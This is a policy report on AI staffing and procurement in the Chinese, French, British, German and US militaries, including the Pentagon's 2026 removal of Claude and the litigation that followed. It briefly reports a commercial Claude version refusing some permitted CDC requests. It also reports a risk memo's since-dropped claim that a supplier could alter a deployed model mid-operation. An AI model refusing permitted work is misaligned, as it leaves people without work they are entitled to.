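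These authors worried about collecting and managing military data, building good sensors, protecting networks and keeping communications working in a major war. They also doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat, and considered the PLA's technical standards and testing too weak. Some of the articles also raised workforce problems, but Bresnick chose to analyze technology, standards and testing instead. The absence of a staff shortage from his findings therefore does not show that Chinese experts think staffing is unimportant.

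More recent articles do discuss the people who use AI. *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, reviewed more than 100 publications from January 2024 to July 2025 and found repeated concern that commanders do not understand AI well enough to use it. An article in the PLA's official newspaper compared AI to a violin and argued that "what really matters is the skill of the player". Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, wrote that users must ask a model the right questions, know its limits and accept responsibility for the results, because the model cannot.

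An older concern is the quality of the PLA's officers. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for those who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. CSET analyzed the PLA's requests to companies and found that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. The obvious risk is that an officer who cannot judge a situation alone may also be unable to tell when the software is wrong.

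Chinese authors mostly propose training as the remedy. They want standard AI courses, a library of worked examples and better career incentives for people with AI skills. One group suggested lending PLA personnel to large civilian construction projects that use AI, so that they could bring the experience back. In June 2025 the PLA turned one of NUDT's colleges into a separate university for its Information Support Force, the branch that runs military networks. The university teaches subjects such as big data and computer vision to future technical officers. Wang and colleagues expect the PLA to deal with its lack of AI skills by outsourcing or by sending people elsewhere for training.

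Journal articles may not accurately describe what happens in PLA units. Authors may avoid criticizing the PLA too openly, and censors may remove articles that do. But someone who teaches AI to officers has a reason to say that officers need more teaching. In Wang and colleagues' account, none of these authors measured how many commanders lacked AI skills.

### Can the PLA use what it buys?

The contracts partly support the view that military-civil fusion gives the PLA access to industry's experts without having to match industry's pay. A company engineer can spend four months on a PLA project without taking a pay cut, passing a military medical exam or moving to Changsha. The PLA still pays for that engineer's time, at a price that has to cover a company salary, but it does not have to change its own pay scale or employ the engineer for the rest of the year. The US government buys expertise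 in the same way, so this advantage is not specific to one-party rule.

Alternatively, the PLA may still lack people who can use what it buys. Wang and colleagues found reports of PLA units using AI in logistics, education and training simulations, but only conceptual discussions of using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of autonomous machines. Secrecy could explain some of that difference. In March 2026 the military expert Zhang Junshe told Guo (郭, 2026) that the PLA had largely completed its mechanization but had only just begun to adopt AI. Guo's Global Times report, *国防支出首提“智能化”*, covered the first defense budget to name AI-driven modernization as a spending priority.

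Both readings can be true, because they concern different people. The PLA seems able to get engineers to build and adapt AI systems through its own institutes, the defense universities and many willing companies. Chinese authors most often find commanders lacking, and low pay is an unlikely reason for that, since few infantry officers have offers from AI companies. Doubling the pay of the PLA's AI engineers might improve its laboratories, but it would not teach brigade commanders when to distrust an AI system's recommendation.

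Pay may matter more for the PLA's technical staff, who work between the companies and the commanders. They have to specify systems, test them and send back those that fail, and people with those skills could earn far more in industry. CSET found the PLA's requests to companies strikingly detailed, so at least some PLA offices know what to ask for. It is less certain that they can check what arrives, because many of the writers Bresnick cites complained about weak testing. Those complaints could reflect a lack of testers, but poor data and missing standards would lead to them too. The PLA has not published how many of its testing posts are vacant or how many testers leave for companies.

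## AI recruitment in European armed forces

European defense ministries answer to parliaments, so more is publicly known about their AI staff than about the PLA's, though how much they disclose varies a good deal. The head of France's defense AI agency has given lawmakers a headcount and explained how he pays recruits. British lawmakers took evidence on pay and careers but could not establish which AI skills their ministry needs. The German government has refused to tell parliament how many of its defense IT security posts are empty.

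### France's defense AI agency

In May 2024 the French armed forces ministry set up an agency, AMIAD, to develop AI and put it into service. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, came from Google DeepMind. In 2015 he had designed Artemis IA, a program for storing and processing the ministry's data. He described the agency's first months at a parliamentary hearing in January 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Bertrand Rondepierre*, 2025).

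AMIAD started with about 50 experts whom the ministry already employed, and hired another 50 to 60 within months. It had 105 staff on January 1, 2025. The goal is 300 by 2026, according to AMIAD's slide presentation *Défense et IA* (2024). To reach 300 by the end of 2026, the agency would need a net gain of about eight people a month. It hired six to eight a month in its first eight months, when it presumably had few leavers to replace. If a tenth of its staff left each year, it would need about ten recruits a month.

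Rondepierre said the civil service had few AI specialists, so he had to look outside it. France's interministerial digital directorate, Dinum, publishes reference pay scales that give him some latitude. He told lawmakers that matching private pay was neither possible nor desirable. Under the new scales, he said, salary was not an obstacle to hiring, which he called real progress. AMIAD was still using the scales in 2026, when its advertisement *Ingénieur IA F/H*, for an engineer with five to ten years' experience, referred candidates to the Dinum scale instead of naming a salary.

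This is the clearest statement by any official in the three countries that a public body can hire AI staff without matching industry pay. However, it comes from a new director describing his own agency, and he had no way of knowing who had decided not to apply after seeing the pay scale.

He attributed the agency's appeal mostly to the work. He was astonished by how many people got in touch after the minister announced the agency, and he had hardly needed to advertise. Some were engineers returning to Europe, probably because of the political situation, who wanted to give their country a few years. He thought the main site's location in Brittany also attracted people. Some of his experts had gone to sea on the warship *Forbin*. He argued that French engineers had emigrated partly for money and partly because nobody had shown them clear opportunities at home.

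Rondepierre expects many of his recruits to leave for large companies and planned the agency accordingly. He also wants about 10% of the staff, some 30 people, to come from the armed forces. They are operational personnel, not programmers, and return to their units after two or three years. The aim is to give future commanders a working knowledge of AI, which Chinese authors say many PLA commanders lack. At that size, the scheme would send back only 10 to 15 people a year.

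When lawmakers asked whether he had enough money and people, Rondepierre said he did for now. France plans to spend about €2 billion on defense AI by 2030, including on a supercomputer called Asgard. The ministry expected Asgard to be running by the end of 2025 and to be Europe's largest classified machine for AI. But Rondepierre admitted that retraining a single large language model for defense would take up the entire computer then available. More machines would let his engineers try things faster.

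He was more worried about data. The ministry's secrecy rules, written when documents were on paper and locked in safes, keep intelligence, tactical and logistics data apart. His main task for 2025 was to find ways of combining them. Engineers on higher pay would still have had to wait for this data.

AMIAD also gets expertise without hiring it. In February 2026 it agreed to set up a joint robotics laboratory with the engineering school ENSTA, according to Theatrum Belli's *Création d’un laboratoire dédié à l’IA et de la robotique*. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision-making* reports that AMIAD also manages a three-year agreement with the French developer Mistral AI. Rondepierre told lawmakers that if a company offers the right quality at the right price and in time, he has no reason to use his own staff. But he wants enough staff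 to audit what he buys, and to take over if foreign developers stop publishing their models.

### What British lawmakers heard

Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) has no headcount comparable to Rondepierre's. The fullest account of its AI staffing is the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), which draws on written submissions and on hearings in February and March 2024.

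Witnesses agreed that MOD salaries were well below the market rate. The committee also cited Sir Lawrence Freedman, a professor of war studies, who told the House of Lords in 2023 that some important civil service technology jobs offered "ludicrous salaries" and that people coming from the private sector would almost have to halve their pay. Paul Lincoln, then the MOD's second most senior official, replied that the ministry had since adopted a pay framework for digital staff that offered "the median private sector rate". The framework could add up to £18,000 a year for staff in three civil service grades.

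The witnesses and Lincoln may have had different workers in mind, since the median digital employee earns much less than an AI specialist with offers from several companies. For someone earning £120,000 who would get £60,000 at the MOD, the full £18,000 would close less than a third of the gap. UK AISI's largest allowance is about four times as much, so British pay rules allow much larger payments when ministers want them.

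Defense contractors also struggle to offer competitive pay. Witnesses told the House of Commons Defence Committee that companies bidding for defense contracts compete on price, which holds salaries down. If so, a ministry that contracts out AI work may be relying on firms that also lose candidates to the technology industry.

Higher pay would not remove every obstacle to recruitment. Toby Breckon, a professor of computer vision at Durham University, said that few British computer science graduates go into defense. His own students often take well-paid jobs in city centers, with flexible hours and the freedom to publish their research. The MOD could not let its staff publish classified work. An executive at the defense company Leonardo said that secrecy also makes it harder to attract people to defense careers.

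The evidence on security clearance came mainly from suppliers. Andrew van der Lem, head of defense at the British company Faculty AI, said that a company new to defense cannot deliver anything if its staff don't get clearance quickly. Faculty had an interest in faster clearance, but it also reported that the process had recently improved and that certifying small companies' IT systems was still difficult. This evidence doesn't show how many people gave up on an MOD job while waiting for clearance.

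More proposals concerned careers than any other subject. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, thought it unrealistic to recruit a 16-year-old and expect them to serve for 20 years on military pay while becoming a world expert in AI. Simona Soare of Lancaster University suggested bringing in specialists from companies for four to six years. Others favored "zig-zag" careers, in which people move between the armed forces and industry, though the Leonardo executive said earlier attempts had been difficult. A 2023 review of military careers had already recommended more such movement, and a senior general conceded that the changes could be happening faster.

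The most damaging finding was that the MOD had published very little about which AI skills it needed. In June 2022 it promised a framework setting out those skills, but was still working on it in late 2024. It did not appoint a lead for AI talent and skills until June 2024. Without the framework, the ministry can't tell which posts would justify a pay premium, and lawmakers can't check how many are vacant.

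Some of the expertise is also in the wrong place. RAND Europe told the committee that technical knowledge of AI was concentrated in the Defence AI Centre and the MOD's research laboratory, while officials in the military commands decided what to buy. A department organized like this could employ good specialists and still buy poorly, because the officials signing contracts may never have met those specialists. About forty senior leaders had taken a digital course, but at the time of the hearings it included only one session on AI.

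The House of Commons Defence Committee asked the Ministry of Defence (MOD) to map its skills gaps, create career paths for AI specialists and make it easier for them to move in and out of defense. The committee published the government's reply, *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025), in April 2025. That month a defense minister, Lord Coaker, told the House of Lords that the MOD had more than 400 AI-related projects and programs (Ministry of Defence (2025)). That figure does not measure how many people are available to work on them.

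The pay measures announced around then and since cover much broader groups than AI specialists. The MOD planned to test a skills-based pay supplement on a group of engineers from spring 2025, according to a ministerial answer reproduced by Beyond the Vote. *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), sent to parliament by the technology department, DSIT, reports that 36 organizations across government had adopted a digital pay framework by May 2026, and that ministers wanted digital, data and cyber staff to grow from 5% of the civil service to 10% by 2030. Doubling the digital workforce might help the MOD find engineers, or it might leave 36 employers on the same pay framework competing for the same people.

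### Germany's undisclosed vacancies

In autumn 2025, members of the German parliament from the opposition AfD party asked how many IT security posts in the defense ministry and armed forces were unfilled. The ministry refused to say, or to reveal how many such posts it had created since 2022 and at which pay grades. The Bundesregierung's *Cybersicherheit und Personalzuwachs im Bereich IT-Sicherheit im Geschäftsbereich des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung* (2025) argues that attackers could use staffing figures to work out how well defended the ministry's networks were. The ministry also refused to deposit the figures in parliament's office for classified documents.

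A list of vacancies by unit might well help an attacker, but a single total would help much less. Auditors in the United States have published staffing levels for military cyber specialties. Because the German government refused to give the figures, nobody outside it can say whether these posts are hard to fill or whether pay is the reason. The question was about IT security, so even a full answer would not have given the number of AI specialists.

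Ilg's *Digital rearmament* reports that the armed forces received 88,300 applications for civilian jobs in one year, 41% more than the year before, and 51,200 for military service. These public figures are encouraging, but they cover every kind of work, and as with the US Tech Force, many applicants do not necessarily mean many recruits.

In May 2025, after parliament had loosened the constitutional limit on borrowing, Germany's federal audit office warned that money alone would not be enough and that the armed forces also had to change their organization and staffing (Bundesrechnungshof's *Bericht nach § 99 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung über den Handlungsbedarf bei der Bundeswehr* (2025)). This supports the case for looking beyond pay, though the warning was not about AI staff in particular.

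The ministry's plans imply a growing need for such staff. Under BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), in force since April 2026, the armed forces should be able to run AI systems without outside interference and develop them further on their own data. They should avoid closed commercial software where possible and must regularly test systems for errors and bias. Following this policy would take more engineers than buying finished products and trusting the supplier.

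Training is the first of the policy's three fields of action, with separate sections for general staff, managers and people with particular tasks, but there is no separate section on recruitment. The ministry may cover hiring elsewhere, perhaps in the classified version on which the public one is based. Training existing employees can produce competent users and some deployment specialists, but hiring is a faster way to get people who can adapt a model to military data or find its faults.

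### How recruitment differs from the United States

Private employers in most of Europe pay engineers less than American ones do, so European defense ministries usually face a smaller pay gap than their American counterpart. This advantage shrinks for the best AI specialists, because American companies recruit them in Europe for far more than public bodies pay. Rondepierre's move from Google DeepMind shows that some people will leave such employers for a ministry, but one director's case doesn't show that such moves are common.

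European nationality rules resemble American ones but apply to smaller populations. Breckon pointed out that many people who study or work on AI in Britain are not British, which causes difficulties on sensitive projects. The Pentagon also excludes foreigners from cleared work, but it can recruit from about five times as many citizens as Britain can. A German engineer can take a job at a company in Paris far more easily than a post that involves French military secrets.

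Civil service grades restrict pay in Europe much as the General Schedule does in the United States. Of the three countries, France has loosened them the most for AI staff, by paying contract employees on scales designed for digital jobs. Britain has kept its grades and pays supplements on top of them.

Ministries have long relied on a sense of mission to make up for low pay, and both Rondepierre and the British witnesses counted on it. Engineers who want to work on national defense can now do so at new defense companies that pay in shares and have no civil service grades. Helsing, a German company that builds AI for weapons, and its American rival Anduril both operate in Britain. Government jobs are more secure than jobs at start-ups, however. Soare told the House of Commons Defence Committee that fewer than one in five start-ups in the British AI sector last four years or more.

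### Pay, process or scale

France is the best evidence that a ministry can recruit while paying less than industry. It loosened its pay rules and also created a new agency, AMIAD, with direct access to the minister, its own computer and interesting work, so the pay scales alone don't explain its recruitment. The limits Rondepierre described were the agency's computing capacity and its access to data. A tougher test of the pay scales is whether AMIAD has 300 staff at the end of 2026, and how many of its first recruits are still there.

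In Britain, pay probably deters specialists, since the witnesses agreed that it does and the MOD introduced pay supplements in response. But the MOD's process is the more basic failure. Even if it doubled AI salaries, it would still have to decide which skills it wanted and put the people who have them in contact with the officials who buy equipment. The American and Chinese governments also each spend more than four times as much on AI as the British government, which limits what the MOD can attempt but doesn't explain why it took so long to list its needs.

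The German evidence does not support any of the three explanations over the others. The French case rests largely on the testimony of one official, given when his agency was nine months old. The British case rests largely on witnesses heard in early 2024, few of whom had recently turned down or left an MOD job. A vacancy rate for AI posts, a count of refused offers or a survey of leavers from any of these ministries would be stronger evidence than all of that testimony.

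## Dependence on contractors and borrowed staff

A public body that cannot hire AI experts can still buy their work from a company. Armed forces buy most of their equipment, and an air force can be strong without building its own jets. Buying becomes a problem when the officials who sign the contract cannot tell whether the product is good, or cannot get rid of it if it isn't.

### From a missing engineer to a captive customer

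Suppose a defense agency wants software that picks out the urgent items from thousands of intelligence reports, but employs nobody who could write it. Its shortage could turn into dependence in four steps:

1. **Building:** the agency has no engineers, so it hires a company.
2. **Specifying:** nobody at the agency knows what error rate to demand, so officials write the requirements in terms they learned from the company's sales staff.
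3. **Testing:** the agency has no evaluators, so it accepts the company's own demonstration as proof that the software works.
4. **Switching:** two years later a rival offers something better, but nobody can compare the products or estimate the cost of moving, so the agency renews the contract.

Staff who never build or test anything don't learn how to, so each step makes the next more likely, but an agency can stop after the first. Bertrand Rondepierre, who heads France's defense AI agency, buys from companies but wants enough staff to audit what he buys. He is trying to run an informed buyer, a public body with enough in-house expertise to specify what it needs, test what a supplier offers and refuse it if necessary.

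| Informed buyer's task | Can outsiders do it? | What the state needs of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem to solve | They can advise | Officials who know both the work and the limits of AI |
| Write requirements and contract terms | They can draft, if they have no stake in who wins | Someone able to challenge the draft |
| Test the product | Yes, if they are independent of the supplier | Evaluators who choose the tests and understand the results |
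| Connect it to data and maintain it | Yes | Enough engineers to brief a new supplier |
| Keep an alternative ready | Partly | A record of where each product is in use |
| Refuse or withdraw the product | No | An official with the authority and trustworthy technical advice |

Outsiders can do much of this work, but the state needs its own staff to judge whether they did it well. Judging the work takes far fewer people than building everything in-house.

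### Swapping the model inside Maven

Pentagon analysts use Maven, a system supplied by the data company Palantir, to work through intelligence data. Maven relied on Anthropic's model, Claude, until 2026, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a reprint of a BBC report. The Pentagon therefore depended on Palantir and, through it, on Anthropic.

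In early March 2026, after a dispute over how Claude could be used, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove it from all Pentagon systems within 180 days. The order was an unplanned test of how easily the Pentagon could switch models. On September 10, about a week after the deadline, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models. He told reporters that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, seven months after the order.

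*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the switch from Claude had no operational impact. Michael told Vincent that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's model, Grok, far faster than either. Both men had an interest in saying so, since Sankar's company sells Maven and Michael had written the case for removing Claude. Michael gave no test results to support the comparison.

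Even so, seven months is quick for a change to classified systems. Palantir's engineers presumably did much of the work on Maven, so the Pentagon could drop Anthropic while keeping Palantir. Replacing Palantir would be much harder, because the Pentagon would also have to move its data, rebuild links to other systems and get its analysts used to a new one. A larger in-house engineering team would matter a great deal then, though it might have made little difference to the switch from Anthropic.

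### Four contracts and one classified model

The Pentagon had tried to spread its purchases among several companies. In July 2025 it made agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Anthropic's two-year agreement was worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon may have paid much less than that maximum.

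Despite these four agreements, Michael said, the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". He evidently meant for classified work, because Google's model was already running on an unclassified system. He called this reliance a mistake regardless of the dispute, since the supplier might have fallen behind its competitors.

Slow security vetting helps explain how this happened. Anthropic waited 18 months for the clearance that let it support Top Secret projects. A competitor that applied a year later could have had a Pentagon contract and still been unable to work on the most sensitive systems. More AI experts in the Pentagon might have pressed for a second model earlier. But any experienced procurement officer knows the danger of relying on a single supplier, so poor planning and slow vetting explain this failure at least as well as a shortage of AI staff.

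### GenAI.mil

The unclassified system was GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025 to give more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. For almost nine months, it offered only Google's Gemini models. Officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow, but ChatGPT and Grok arrived only on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

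Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil in early July. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes part of the wait to months of security testing. More testers might have shortened the wait, but neither article explains why ChatGPT missed the July date.

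An unnamed official told Vincent that the Pentagon wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock". Offering three chatbots helps, because someone who only types questions can switch between them in seconds. Switching is harder once an office has built its own tools. The military version of ChatGPT lets users create customized assistants for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms, and an office that relies on twenty of these would have to rebuild them for Gemini. The Pentagon has to keep track of what its offices are building, or it may become locked in without intending to.

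Another official complained about the platform rather than the models. The official, who pays for Claude at home, estimated that they can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official connect other software to the models, build AI agents or use a model inside an email inbox. Access may vary, since a Pentagon team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. One person's estimate of their own productivity is weak evidence, but adding the missing features is work for engineers who adapt and deploy AI. Having more of these engineers in-house would probably help more with this problem than with the Pentagon's other difficulties with commercial models, unless security rules forbid the connections.

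In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, had trouble specifying what it needed. It used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, instead of the version Anthropic had adapted for government. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to fix the problem. A better-informed buyer might have asked for the government version at the start, if Anthropic was already offering it to health agencies.

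### The dispute over permitted uses

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. Pentagon officials wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both had always been in its terms for the Pentagon, but Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not see how the Pentagon was using the model.

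On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threat of a label implied that the Pentagon could manage without Claude, which was inconsistent with threatening to compel its supply. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

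Hegseth used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts:

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement statute for national security systems | A 2018 supply chain security act |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

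The two rulings can both stand because the definitions differ. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California judge's conclusions under the narrower law. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it because that court has overturned rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

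### What more experts could have changed

The central disagreement was about who decides how the armed forces use AI, and having more engineers could not have settled it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the Pentagon, arguing that operations become uncertain when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely and reliably.

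However, the Pentagon could have tested the technical part of Amodei's argument, which was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Evaluators could have measured how often the model made serious mistakes in realistic military scenarios. If they had found that Amodei was right, the Pentagon would have been fighting for permission to do something it had no good reason to do yet. It might still have wanted the permission for later versions or as a matter of principle.

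Expertise mattered more to how the Pentagon justified its decision. In a four-page risk memo of March 2, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He repeated the warning in a court declaration on March 17. A week later he dropped it and described only the risk that a future version might behave differently. Rita Lin, the judge in California, found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. An engineer who knew how the Pentagon had installed Claude could have corrected the memo before anyone signed it. But Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to punish a critic and had looked for reasons afterwards. If she is right, better technical advice would have improved the memo without changing the decision.

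Pentagon rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating the contract. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after the reorganizations of 2025, partly because it had the expertise. When one office holds most of the technical knowledge, the people negotiating with a supplier can end up also judging the risk it poses. A second team of experts elsewhere in the Pentagon would have made it easier to separate the two jobs.

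The Pentagon tests AI models, but how well it can do so is less clear. Before it approves a new version of Claude, its staff and outside cloud companies run security checks, give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with reference results and with people's answers. Anthropic answers questions but doesn't supervise the tests. This account comes from Anthropic's head of public sector work, though the government relied on it too. The government's lawyers also told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, ABC News reports.

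Such tests can show that a model does a job well, but they can't rule out a fault that appears only in a situation nobody tried. More evaluators would try more situations, which would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. The uncertainty applies equally to the models that replaced Claude, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

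The appeals court majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" with Anthropic instead of examining every use of Claude by every main contractor, which would have been slow and expensive. An informed buyer would already have known much about how its contractors used Claude. The Pentagon could then have removed Claude from weapons and intelligence systems first and left it in, say, a contractor's accounting software. Hegseth had at first gone further and forbidden military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government later admitted in court that no law allowed this. Industry groups told Lin that their members had seen contracts ended and partnerships frozen, and had no clear guidance on what they had to do.

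The dispute also complicates the idea that a buyer without enough experts has little power over its supplier, because the Pentagon had legal and commercial power over Anthropic however many engineers it employed. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood in full, could cost it multiple billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Karen Henderson, the dissenting appeals judge, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Generals were soon calling small defense AI companies, as Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*.

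Officials could exclude Anthropic from military contracts, but some still wanted its best model, Mythos. In April the company briefed officials on the new model and gave some agencies access to it. News reports cited by Judge Lin said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

### Capital and computing power

Even if the Pentagon paid as well as OpenAI, it would probably still buy its most capable models rather than train them. Training one takes enormous computing power, so salaries are only part of the cost. Even retraining an existing model would have used all of Rondepierre's computing capacity in early 2025. On this view, a defense agency depends on frontier developers because it lacks their capital, not because it pays less, and filling every AI post would not change that.

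The ceiling on Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon averages $100 million a year. That would pay for 200 engineers at $500,000 each, about the median for software engineers at AI companies, and leave nothing for computers. Anthropic said it could lose "multiple billions" of dollars in revenue in 2026, which is at least 20 times that ceiling if the phrase means two billion or more. The company made this estimate for a lawsuit, so it had a reason to aim high. But its other customers clearly bring in far more money than the Pentagon does, and they help to pay for training, so the Pentagon gets the finished model for a fraction of what it would cost to develop alone.

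A military laboratory would have to pay for one training run after another to keep up with several companies that have paying customers. The Pentagon spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year and could arguably afford a frontier model if Congress made it a priority, since governments have paid for bigger projects, but one model would not be enough. Developers train a new model to replace one such as Claude, rather than updating it like ordinary software. The appeals court majority observed that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and Michael said that the leading company changes every month, perhaps every week.

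Open-weight models, which China's military very likely uses already, are a cheaper way to reduce this dependence. An armed force can keep its copy whatever the developer later decides, but it would still have to wait for someone else to train the next version.

The capital explanation is convincing for building frontier models, but much weaker for specifying, testing and switching, which depend more on people than on giant data centers. Fifty engineers and evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, a quarter of the yearly ceiling on Anthropic's agreement alone. At the overall federal pay limit of $253,100, they would cost about $12.7 million. Nobody has established that fifty is the right number, but the Pentagon could afford a team several times larger. With equal pay, the Pentagon would therefore still buy models from the same companies, but it would have a better chance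 of understanding what it had bought.

### Managers on loan

A government that cannot pay experts enough to stay can borrow them. Besides hiring junior technologists, the US Tech Force takes managers on unpaid leave from technology companies. The companies nominate them, according to OPM. In June 2026 FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reported a couple of dozen existing partners, including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Palantir, and named nine new ones.

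A manager who has just arrived on loan from an AI company knows what current models can do, which suppliers exaggerate and what a fair price is. The agency gets this knowledge for a federal salary, which the manager can accept more easily because the low pay will last only a year or two. When the manager returns, the company gets an employee who understands government.

The company may also get back an employee who understands how to sell to government. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Palantir all supply AI to the Pentagon. Bhavin Shah, the founder of Moveworks, one of the new partners, described the program as a chance to increase the use of AI in government. He praised what AI agents do for companies' technical support, which is Moveworks' business, and told FedScoop that "that same capability belongs inside government". He may be right, but government is also a potential market for Moveworks.

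The conflict of interest can arise even when everyone acts honestly. For example, an agency might ask a manager on loan from a company to write the requirements for an AI assistant. She knows her employer's product best, so she lists the features it has and leaves out those it lacks. Her employer then wins the contract fairly under the requirements she wrote. The agency has filled a gap in its staff, but its requirements reflect a supplier's view of what it needs.

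Because Tech Force lets borrowed managers keep their company shares, the main remaining safeguard is to keep them out of decisions that affect their employer. This is harder for AI than for most products, because a manager from a large AI company has an interest in almost any decision about AI, including whether to buy from a competitor or buy nothing. As of June, OPM had not named the company its first borrowed manager came from, so outsiders could not tell which decisions that person should avoid.

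An agency could reduce the risk by publishing each manager's employer and by having permanent staff write requirements, run tests and choose winners. It could also assign managers to areas where their employers have little to sell. But these precautions work best in agencies that need the least help, because they depend on permanent staff who know enough to disagree with the borrowed expert.

Short stays are also a problem. A manager who comes for a year may spend several months waiting for a clearance and learning how the agency works, then leave before the system is in use. The numbers are also tiny. In June 2026 the first borrowed manager was only about to start, while the government had lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles since January 2025. Loans on this scale could improve a few important decisions, but they cannot make up for the loss of so many staff.

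Universities and nonprofit research groups can lend staff under an older law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the lender and the agency share the cost. These experts usually have less at stake in government purchases. But the law excludes for-profit companies, which employ most people with recent experience training frontier models.

### A reserve for emergencies

Some advocates want the government to create a national reserve of AI specialists whom it could borrow in an emergency. The government would vet and clear the reservists in advance, train them together in regular exercises, and call them up if, for example, somebody stole a frontier model or used one to attack the power grid. They would keep their ordinary jobs between emergencies, and the law would protect those jobs while they were away, as it does for military reservists.

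The main argument for a reserve is speed, because federal hiring takes months and a crisis might be over in days. Keeping hundreds of top specialists on the payroll at market salaries would also be expensive, and their knowledge would go out of date while they waited for a crisis.

Brief service also makes the pay gap much easier to bear. Consider an engineer on $500,000 who serves for 20 working days at the top federal daily rate of $629.84:

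- industry pay for 20 of the year's 260 working days: $500,000 × 20 ÷ 260 = $38,462
- federal pay for the same days: 20 × $629.84 = $12,597
- loss: $25,865, about 5% of the engineer's annual pay

An engineer earning $500,000 would lose $302,800 a year by taking a permanent job at the top General Schedule salary of $197,200. Many people who would never consider that might agree to a temporary government assignment, and their employer might make up the difference in pay if ethics rules allowed it.

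A reserve would not remove the other obstacles. Security clearance requirements would still exclude foreigners, and rules on past drug use may exclude or discourage others, particularly in Silicon Valley. Reservists with shares in AI companies would have the same conflicts of interest as borrowed managers, but less time to resolve them. Limits on what reservists may do after leaving government could affect their careers for much longer than the few weeks they served.

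Employers may also refuse to release their staff. If a developer's model were causing the emergency, the developer's own engineers would understand the fault best, and the company would need all of them. If the government did get their help, it would have to trust their account of what their employer had done wrong. Recruiting from several competing companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories would help, because an expert from one could check the work of an expert from another.

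Standing contracts are a simpler alternative. An agency can pay a company to keep cleared experts available at short notice, or add an emergency clause to an existing contract. This avoids federal hiring and pay limits, though the contractor's staff still need clearances. Setting up a large contract with several suppliers takes a long time, so the agency has to start well before it needs help.

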